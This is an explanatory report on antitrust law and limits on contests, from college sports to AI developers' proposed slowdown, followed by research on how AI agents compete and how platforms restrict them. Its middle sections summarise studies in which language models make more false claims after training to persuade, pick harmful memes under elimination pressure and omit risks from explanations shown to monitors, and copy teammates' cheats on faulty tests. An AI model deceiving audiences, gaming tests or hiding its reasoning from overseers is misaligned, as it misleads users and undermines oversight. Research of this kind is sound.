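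An outright ban sometimes blocks a useful agreement. Its defenders accept this because courts that judge each case also make mistakes, allowing some harmful agreements and blocking some useful ones. Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* builds a general approach to competition law around this problem. Suppose each harmful agreement does 10 units of harm, each useful one brings 10 units of benefit, and courts misjudge one agreement in five. Of 100 price-fixing agreements, perhaps 95 are harmful. A ban would block the five useful ones, for a loss of 50. Judging each case would allow 19 harmful agreements and block one useful one, for a loss of 200. If only half of the agreements were harmful, judging each case would still lose 200, but a ban would lose 500. How strictly the law should treat caps on contests therefore depends partly on what share of them are useful.

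### From engineers' fees to college athletes

American judges rarely accept that competition itself does harm, mainly because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to skimp on design, making structures more expensive and less safe. Its argument resembles the one about positional externalities, since one engineer's low bid puts pressure on the others to cut corners too.

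The trial court never investigated whether price competition had made any structure unsafe, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defence that "competition itself is unreasonable" could not succeed. The justices also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because many products, including cars, drugs and food, can cause serious harm. An industry that wants an exemption must ask Congress, which has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers and others. Under the ruling, an engineer who thought it unwise to quote a price early could still decline to do so, as long as the engineer decided this independently.

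Sports leagues are different because rivals must agree on some things, such as a schedule and the rules of the game, before they have anything to sell. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, over its limits on how many football games could be televised and how often each team could appear. The Supreme Court would normally condemn such limits on output outright, but it applied the rule of reason because college football needs some agreements among rivals. The Court still struck down the limits because they raised prices and kept games that viewers wanted to see off the air. The NCAA argued that the limits kept teams evenly matched, but the limits did not restrict what a university could spend on its team.

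Professional leagues have stronger protection for their pay rules because they bargain with unions. In 1989 the NFL's clubs proposed to pay members of new practice squads a flat $1,000 a week, while the union wanted each player to negotiate his own pay. When talks reached an impasse, the clubs imposed the flat rate, and 235 players sued. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court sided with the clubs, reasoning that labour law encourages employers to bargain jointly with a union, which they could hardly do if every joint step exposed them to an antitrust suit.

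The exemption lasts only as long as the bargaining relationship. Players can therefore threaten to dissolve their union and sue, as NFL players did in 2011. Baseball players have this option too in the present lockout, because in 1998 Congress gave major-league players the same antitrust rights as other professional athletes.

Employers who agree to cap pay without a union's involvement have to justify the cap in court. In the early 1990s the NCAA limited the pay of certain assistant coaches to $16,000 a year, partly to control universities' costs. A federal appeals court struck down the limit in *Law v. NCAA* (1998). It held that saving money is not a benefit to competition, since any group of buyers can do that by agreeing to pay less. The NCAA settled with the coaches for about $54.5 million.

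College athletes won a similar case in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The trial judge, Claudia Wilken, had let the NCAA keep its limits on pay unrelated to education but struck down its limits on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships, computers and paid internships. The NCAA appealed the decision to strike down those limits, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The NCAA had argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs, and the justices held that it must prove this like any other business. It had also argued that courts should respect its social mission, and they held that it should take that argument to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that the remaining limits might be illegal too, and suggested collective bargaining as one way to settle the matter.

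### The pay cap for college athletes

The universities instead got a cap by settling a lawsuit. *House v. NCAA*, which the swimmer Grant House and the basketball player Sedona Prince filed in 2020, concerned television revenue and limits on sponsorship. The settlement, which Wilken approved on 6 June 2025, gives past athletes about $2.8 billion over ten years. It also lets each university pay its current athletes directly, up to a total of $20.5 million in 2025–26. That cap was 22 percent of the average revenue that universities in the richest conferences earned from sources such as television and tickets. It rises by 4 percent to about $21.3 million in 2026–27.

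A new body, the College Sports Commission, enforces the cap. Money from outside deals does not count towards the cap, so athletes must report any deal worth $600 or more. Without checks, a wealthy supporter could pay a quarterback $1 million for a single advertisement, and the university would get its player without using any of its allowance. The commission therefore checks whether deals with supporters have a genuine business purpose and a plausible price. Athletes can take a rejected deal to arbitration.

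By the end of 2025 the commission had cleared about 17,000 deals worth $127 million and rejected about 500 worth $15 million, or about a tenth of the money that athletes reported. These figures do not include unreported deals. In January 2026 the commission warned universities about companies that bought the rights to athletes' names without a definite plan to use them.

The commission's authority also depends on the universities it polices. In November 2025 it asked them to sign an agreement accepting its penalties and giving up the right to sue over them. Every university in the largest conferences had to sign, so one refusal could hold up the agreement. The Texas attorney general urged universities in the state not to sign. College athletes have no union, so the labour exemption does not protect the cap. The settlement restricts lawsuits by the people it covers, but state governments and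 others outside it can still challenge the cap.

### European governing bodies that run their own contests

European judges have been more willing to consider a rule's purpose. Two long-distance swimmers, David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, tested positive for the steroid nandrolone in 1999 and eventually served two-year bans. They argued that the permitted level was so low that an athlete could exceed it by eating boar meat. In 2006 the EU's highest court held that competition law applies to sporting rules, but that such a rule is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim, such as a fair contest, and goes no further than that aim requires. The court ruled against the swimmers because they had not shown that the limit was too strict.

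On 21 December 2023 the same court ruled on governing bodies that also earn money from the contests they regulate. In football, FIFA and UEFA had threatened to ban clubs and players who joined the Super League, a breakaway competition that 12 leading clubs announced in 2021. The International Skating Union had threatened skaters with bans of up to life for entering events it had not approved. Two Dutch speed skaters complained because the threat kept them out of a planned event in Dubai.

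The court held that governing bodies may refuse to approve a rival event only if they apply criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. These bodies had not done so. The court also ruled that the more lenient test from the swimmers' case does not cover rules that restrict competition by object. A body that wants to keep such a rule must prove, among other things, that consumers share in the rule's benefits.

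These rulings make it harder to protect a cap by punishing people who leave. World Aquatics' rule against anyone who supports an event that allows doping would face similar questions in Europe. But it has a better justification than the skating rule, because doping can damage athletes' health.

### Should the law tolerate pacts against waste?

A pact that ends a wasteful race frees time and money for better uses, whoever keeps the savings. Michael Sabin's *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* describes an American case in which a court accepted a similar argument. Racing drivers in New England had been outspending each other on new tyre designs, so their association made everyone use a single brand for the season and invited tyre makers to bid for the contract. A tyre maker sued, but in 1984 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, partly because it saved money and shifted the contest towards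 driving skill. The rule is easier to defend than the NCAA's limit on coaches' pay because the tyre makers could still compete for the contract.

Sabin also discusses a 1991 case in which the government sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing not to use financial aid to compete for students. The universities replied that a bidding war would move money from poor students to those with the best grades. MIT lost at trial, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, and the government then settled on terms that allowed most of the practice. Congress also exempted some cooperation on aid from antitrust law.

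In 2022 former students sued 17 universities, alleging that they had used the exemption to hold down aid even though they favoured rich applicants, a practice its terms did not allow. Twelve of the universities agreed to pay about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing. The exemption expired in 2022.

Cartels have long described the competition they want to end as wasteful. In 1897, for example, railways told the Supreme Court that they needed to agree on rates to avoid ruinous competition. Sabin accepts that talk of a wasteful race can be a sham, and would trust the argument more when the people making it have no direct financial interest. But rivals nearly always save money by escaping such a race, so few of them would pass that test.

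Sabin prefers regulation to pacts for the United States. A regulator can adjust a limit as the market changes, while a court usually rules once, after the event. Losing an antitrust case can also mean paying triple damages, a risk that deters useful pacts along with harmful ones. Where an authority can approve agreements in advance, Sabin suggests exemptions that expire after a set period, so that regulators can see how a limit works before making it permanent.

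### The AI developers' proposed slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that commercial rivalry makes AI's risks worse. He proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. He asks the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Within days OpenAI said it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

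On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers. They argue that leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI joined an illegal pact by publicly agreeing with Amodei, and that the pact would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public reports show no ruling as of early December.

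The subscribers must first show that an agreement exists. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody committed to a particular pace. If the subscribers can prove an agreement, the engineers' case will help them, because a threat to public safety did not excuse the engineers' ban on bidding.

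Shared safety standards would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay better models. In a footnote to the engineers' ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld some safety-related restrictions on marketing that did not harm competition. A common test for dangerous behaviour might qualify, but an agreed delay looks more like a limit on output.

The proposed slowdown also differs from a pact against wasted effort, because the developers' efforts do not simply cancel out. Their value to outsiders, b in the first section, is positive for subscribers, who get better models, but could be strongly negative for everyone else if the race leads to a disaster. An American court may not weigh that risk against the benefit to subscribers, so developers who want an agreed limit need help from Congress.

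Senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance. One expert warns that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubts that the engineers' ruling lets agencies accept any loss of competition for the sake of safety.

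The Justice Department can already tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. It and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work through existing routes than the debate over a waiver suggests. But government guidance would not stop subscribers from suing for triple damages.

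Critics suspect the developers' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A common speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage, as the Washington treaty's ratio did, whereas a limit that is stricter for leaders, like Formula One's, would reduce it.

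### Who may set the limit

Each developer may restrain itself without anyone's permission. Alongside *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that do not.

A legislature can impose the same limit on everyone, and rivals may lobby for it together, because American antitrust law protects joint appeals to government. Amodei's second essay asks for legislation that includes speed limits. A voluntary accord gives companies less protection from antitrust law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed one that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight committees on company boards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'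 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A president's signature does not exempt companies from antitrust law.

A platform operator can usually limit a contest among its users without an exemption, because the Sherman Act's ban on agreements applies only to agreements between at least two independent parties. An exchange that adds a speed bump, or a job site that limits applications from AI agents, is normally making its own business decision. The operator loses this protection if it is carrying out a deal among its users. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had used its e-book store contracts to organise price-fixing among five publishers. Sellers who jointly asked a marketplace to stop their AI agents from undercutting each other would run a similar risk.

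A dominant platform must also be careful when it competes under its own rules. If a marketplace capped how often outside shopping agents could search but exempted its own agent, it would be favouring itself in a contest it regulates. The European court found that football's governing bodies were able to favour themselves in this way. The cap would be much easier to defend if its criteria were published and applied to the marketplace's own agent too.

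## What AI agents do when they compete with one another

A marketplace that wants to limit its users' AI agents needs to know how those agents compete. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulated markets, where they can change one rule and keep everything else the same. The agents are language models such as GPT-5, which read a description of the market and choose what to do next.

### Taking the first offer

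In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and extras such as parking, received offers and paid for one.

When offers arrived one after another, the agents usually took the first. It won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third offer rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first offer won 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage for speed over quality, but their figures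 compare offers only by order of arrival, so they do not show how much better a late offer must be to win.

Such a bias gives businesses a reason to spend money on being faster than their rivals. Suppose three equally good contractors compete for jobs that bring a total profit of $100 a day, and the customers' agents choose as GPT-4.1 did. The fastest contractor gets $60, the next about $27 and the slowest about $13. A contractor that spends nothing on speed still gets at least $13. If the biggest spender is always the fastest, as in an all-pay auction, the three raise their spending until each expects to keep only that $13, which means they spend about $60 a day in total. If the first offer always wins, they spend the whole $100. The businesses in the simulation did not compete this way because they did not learn from earlier sales.

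The better models showed little preference for the first option when options appeared together. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses in a search list about equally often, regardless of its position. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between New York hotels shown side by side, and 23 of them responded to the hotels' features. The other five, all small, picked the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. A platform might therefore remove much of the advantage of answering first by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them together, as a batch auction does with orders, though neither study tested this. *PriceBench* also does not show whether newer models still take the first offer when offers arrive one at a time.

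Sellers may escalate different inputs depending on which model does the buying. On the same hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, because GPT-5.4 gave price much more weight relative to quality. Hotels would compete for GPT-5.4's users by cutting prices and for Phi-4 Mini's by raising their review scores.

An AI system may also gain by entering a market early. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose among competing AI systems and gradually favoured those that had answered them correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 58 percent of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was present from the start, but 36 percent when it entered halfway through. With only ten users, the exact shares mean little, but an advantage like this would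 encourage developers to release systems sooner.

### Price cuts and sealed bids

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market in which agents competed by cutting prices. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or gave up that round's income to train. Clients weighed an agent's price against its reputation for the kind of work involved. Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15 percent, and its winning bids averaged only 55 percent of the client's budget.

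The researchers then changed what bidders could see. When the platform kept prices secret, winning bids averaged 71 percent of the budget. When it revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut them and the average fell to 61 percent. Revealing these prices lowered winning bids in every version of the market the researchers tried. It also led agents to train less on average, though this effect varied more.

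A price cut moves money from the worker to the client, whereas money spent on speed is wasted. But the cut does harm if the work gets worse. Sealed bids protect the workers' income at the clients' expense, unless the workers use that income to improve. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee helped clients more directly, raising their average benefit on the study's scale from 0.31 to 0.66. The simulation leaves out the cost of computing, which would limit how low real bids could go.

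Agents also won more business by reasoning better. Chiu and colleagues prompted some agents to assess their own competitiveness, study their rivals and plan ahead. Each of these agents took 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for each agent that used the same model with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Rivals can copy a prompt, so this advantage might not last, and everyone could end up paying for more computing per bid.

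However, agents do not always undercut each other. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade once a round, and the market worked best with about six trades at around $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. Agents running on GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, because they kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting the other side's price. They missed between a third and two-thirds of the possible gains. Agents running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, capturing 91 percent of the possible gains by the last round. This result qualifies an earlier finding by Jia and Yuan (2024) that such markets do not settle at all. The agents were told to maximise profit,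 but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, bidders choose between those two risks only once. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) analysed a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's question and earn a reward for a good answer. Suppose answering is worth 10 to the best agent and 6 to its rival. If the best agent bids 5 to save money and the rival bids 5.50, the rival wins and 4 of value is lost. In theory, such auctions can lose up to 37 percent of the best possible value.

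With 110 models bidding, the calculated loss was only 0.8 percent, because close rivals leave little room to bid low. In the worst outcome the researchers looked for, the loss was 5.1 percent when one strong model faced three weak ones, and 0.8 percent when two strong models faced two weak ones. A platform could supply a missing close rival by entering its own model, but it would have to announce the model's value and bid exactly that, because otherwise it could easily favour itself. The researchers calculated the bids from theory rather than having language models make them. Live agents might do worse, given how GPT-5.4 held out for single cents.

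### Winning audiences with false claims

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. The audience was twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, who chose between pairs of messages and explained why. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, on the audience's comments too. The table gives that version's results. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no gain.

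| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

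The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. Comparing figures for the same model and training method still shows more deception in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. A model can also win without deceiving more, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

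The gains with the simulated audience also appeared with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou tested trained models against untrained ones. If every seller trained its model the same way, deception would escalate, since each seller should again win about half the time but the additional false claims would remain. A platform could check claims against the product's specifications before publishing them, but El and Zou did not test such a rule.

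### The threat of elimination

Rules that remove weak competitors can make agents behave worse. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose memes about news events to post in online communities and earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as ones that mocked a disability. When agents had to reach a karma target to stay in the simulation, they chose harmful memes 14.8 percentage points more often on average, and the rate rose for all ten models. A manual check of 380 such choices classed 228 as merely edgy, so the figures overstate serious harm.

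In a controlled comparison of three models, adding the elimination rule in calm language raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent. Telling the models to maximise karma aggressively did not raise the rate, nor did threatening language, nor did a higher target alone. This suggests that the models were not just obeying prompts that told them to win. A platform that drops its lowest-ranked agents could therefore worsen their conduct even if nobody tells them to win at any cost.

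Harmful memes were a bad choice even for an agent that cared only about karma, because they had a 30 percent chance of removal and earned about half as much on average as the best harmless ones. In a tournament among all ten models, the top three were the ones that chose harmful memes least often. However, the researchers set these payoffs, and a real platform might reward outrage more.

Penalties did not seem to deter the agents. In the tournament, they chose harmful memes 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent after a round without one. Part of this gap exists because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most removed. Based on the tournament's figures, we would expect rates of about 50 and 45 percent, respectively, even if no model changed its behaviour. In a better test, the announced chance of removal rose from 30 to 50 percent, and harmful choices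 did not fall. A deterrent that works in theory, like the detection rates in the doping example, may fail with agents that do not consider the chance of being caught.

Pressure also made the agents' explanations less useful to a monitor. Without pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43 percent of the time.

### Cheating that spreads

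*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on a version of GPT-5.6, few cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a shared record showing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too.

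Changing the rules reduced cheating. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted anything. In one test without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends using hidden tests before accepting any work.

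The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Which models cheat least may therefore depend on the task or the version.

Vaid's agents were teammates and gained nothing by outdoing each other. Rivals on a leaderboard would have another reason to copy an accepted cheat, since honest work would rank below it, but they would also have more reason to report it.

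## Limits that platforms already place on AI agents

The operator of a real platform can change its rules much as the researchers did in their simulated markets. A marketplace decides whose agents may log in, what software they may run, how to rank their offers and which accounts to close. These powers resemble a sports league's control over entry, equipment, scoring and expulsion.

But a marketplace may run its own agents, whereas a league doesn't field a team. Amazon's Buy for Me feature, for example, orders goods from other companies' websites. Platforms may also profit from the activity that a limit would reduce. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let ticket brokers exceed purchase limits and collected fees both when the brokers bought tickets and when they resold them. The companies dispute this.

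Platforms also lose users more easily than leagues lose clubs, because a seller can list the same goods on several sites. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings to shoppers' agents, as Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*. A marketplace much stricter than Shopify may lose buyers who like to shop through an agent.

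### Caps on entries

On 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. It had noticed some researchers submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, according to its Federal Register notice (2025). According to the copy on FR Tracker, AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 each. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*.

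The cap stops one person from taking up reviewers' time with 40 applications, but it does little to limit the total number, because few researchers had averaged more than six a year. If the average researcher now submits two a year and AI makes writing them take little effort, the total could triple before everyone reached the cap.

The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. This rule is much harder to check than a limit on the number of applications, because the agency cannot watch anyone write them. The agency relies partly on universities to check, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* tells researchers there to certify that the ideas are their own.

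Conferences on AI research have limited how many papers each author may submit, with little effect on the total. AAAI, one of the largest, allows ten per author. It sent 12,957 papers to review for its 2025 meeting and 23,680 for its 2026 meeting. CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, introduced a limit of 25 for 2025, and submissions still rose by 13 percent, to 13,008. These caps don't limit the number of authors, so new authors can still increase the total, much as new entrants undid the cap in the first section's model.

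Such caps can also hurt people who kept to them. If a professor is an author on 12 papers and the limit is 10, the conference has to reject two, and each may be a student's only submission. Cao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that no way of choosing which papers to reject can always avoid this.

The 2026 IJCAI conference instead charged $100 per paper, and waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. This works like a luxury tax. The fee is small compared with the months of work that people put into a paper. But in 2024 the company Sakana AI reported that its automated system could write one for about $15, and the fee makes such a paper almost eight times as expensive.

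Amazon's self-publishing service has limited authors to three new titles a day since September 2023, amid complaints about AI-written books. That still allows more than 1,000 books a year, so it restrains only people who publish in bulk.

### Caps on computing

In 2008 the program Rybka won the World Computer Chess Championship on a cluster of 40 processor cores. The organisers limited every program to eight cores in 2009, but dropped the limit a year later and instead added a separate championship in which all programs ran on identical machines. Rybka finished first in all three years, so the cap did not change the winner. In 2011 the organisers took away its titles for copying code from other programs, a violation much harder to detect than extra cores.

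Organisers can avoid inspecting hardware by running entrants' programs themselves. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, does this for many of them. In the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, each entry had 12 hours on four graphics processors with no internet connection. That is about $50 of computing for 240 puzzles, or about 20 cents each.

Without such a budget, a competitor can buy a higher score by paying for more computing. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on an earlier set of ARC puzzles within a $10,000 limit. It scored 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

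The budget covers only the final run, so teams can spend as much as they like on training beforehand. The winners of the 2025 contest, who worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, generated a large set of artificial puzzles to train their model. Formula One's limits on simulation similarly leave teams free to query trained models. A marketplace could run its users' agents on its own computers and give them equal time, but users could still pay for better models unless the marketplace supplied the models too.

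Contests also cap the number of attempts, because each score reveals something about the hidden test. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week. In 2015 its organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months. They barred Baidu for a year.

### Ticket limits and the law against bots

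Sellers of concert tickets often limit how many each customer may buy. In 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which made it illegal to get around the technical controls that enforce these limits. The Act doesn't stop a fan from using software to buy the permitted number of tickets.

Enforcement has been slow. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers. They agreed to judgments of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford more. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it used thousands of accounts to buy almost 380,000 tickets in about a year. The broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per customer.

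That is fewer than six tickets per account, but more than 45 times the limit for one buyer. The broker denies using bots. Either way, the limit failed because the seller applied it to each account rather than each buyer.

### Rules on shopping agents

Marketplaces have mostly tried to control which agents may enter, rather than limit how much each may do. According to *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (Mingas, 2026), eBay's user agreement has forbidden "buy-for-me agents" and other tools that try to place orders without human review since 20 February 2026. Under this rule, an agent can search at any speed but can buy only as fast as a person can approve its orders.

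Meta's assistant Muse could browse eBay until the autumn, and one customer used it to compile a daily list of watches for sale. By November eBay was blocking it at least some of the time. Apetrei reports that Muse then sent some users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay said it had no blanket ban and allowed some agents to search, but it did not explain why Muse had lost access. Morton (2026) reports in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* that Depop, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, will begin restricting agents in the United States on 1 January 2027.

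Agents can harm rival buyers. In October, journalists found that Muse could keep an item on hold at The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. A human shopper could do this too, but would soon get tired of it. If many buyers' agents did the same, they would compete to put each item on hold first and then keep it from other buyers, whether or not their users meant to buy it. The RealReal updated its bot controls after the report. A limit on how often a customer may hold the same item would also work, and would apply equally to people and agents.

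Amazon has gone further than eBay. Its policy for sellers, in force since March 2026, requires AI agents to identify themselves and to stop using its services if Amazon asks. In November 2025 Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. A judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts the following March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

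The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under an anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the user's own machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is only a tool. They added that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (MediaPost, 2026).

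The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this reasoning, a platform can hold an agent's user to a limit even when it has no claim against the agent's maker under the hacking laws.

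On 20 September, Amazon relied on its terms to begin blocking Muse. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

### Who is behind the agent?

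A limit on each agent does little if one person or firm can run thousands of them. If a marketplace allows each agent 100 searches an hour, a buyer who wants 100,000 an hour can start 1,000 agents, because copying software costs almost nothing. One researcher's study of cheating, described in the previous section, used about 20,000 agents. The limit therefore has to apply to each person or firm, and the platform has to know which agents belong to whom.

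Most websites still ask automated visitors to identify themselves. A file called robots.txt lists the programs that may visit and the pages they may read, but its instructions are only advisory (Modern Retail, 2025). A program can ignore them or give a false name. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Meta's Muse gave no name that Amazon could list in its robots.txt file.

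Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. In a system called Web Bot Auth, an agent's developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature identifies the developer but not the customer, so a website can't use it to tell whether a thousand agents belong to one broker or to separate families.

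*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to close that gap. A user would log in with an identity service and give the agent a signed token that states whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The platform could then add up the activity of all the agents with tokens from the same user. But the total would only be as reliable as the identity service, since a person with several email accounts might be able to log in as several users.

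Some proposals therefore require proof that each account belongs to a different human. In one method, existing members vouch for newcomers. Another, used by the company World (formerly Worldcoin), scans the iris. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, suggest that a trusted body give each person one credential, which would let them prove they are a distinct human without revealing their name.

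A person can still lend or sell a genuine credential. In 2023, buyers in China could reportedly get a World account verified with someone else's iris for about $30. Whether that price deters cheating depends on how much an extra entry is worth. According to the FTC, Key Investment Group paid nearly $57 million for its tickets and resold some of them for about $64 million, a gain of at least $18 a ticket before fees. At that rate, the gain on six tickets to a single concert would be about $110, more than the $30 price of an identity. The same check would probably deter cheating in a contest where an extra entry is worth a few dollars.

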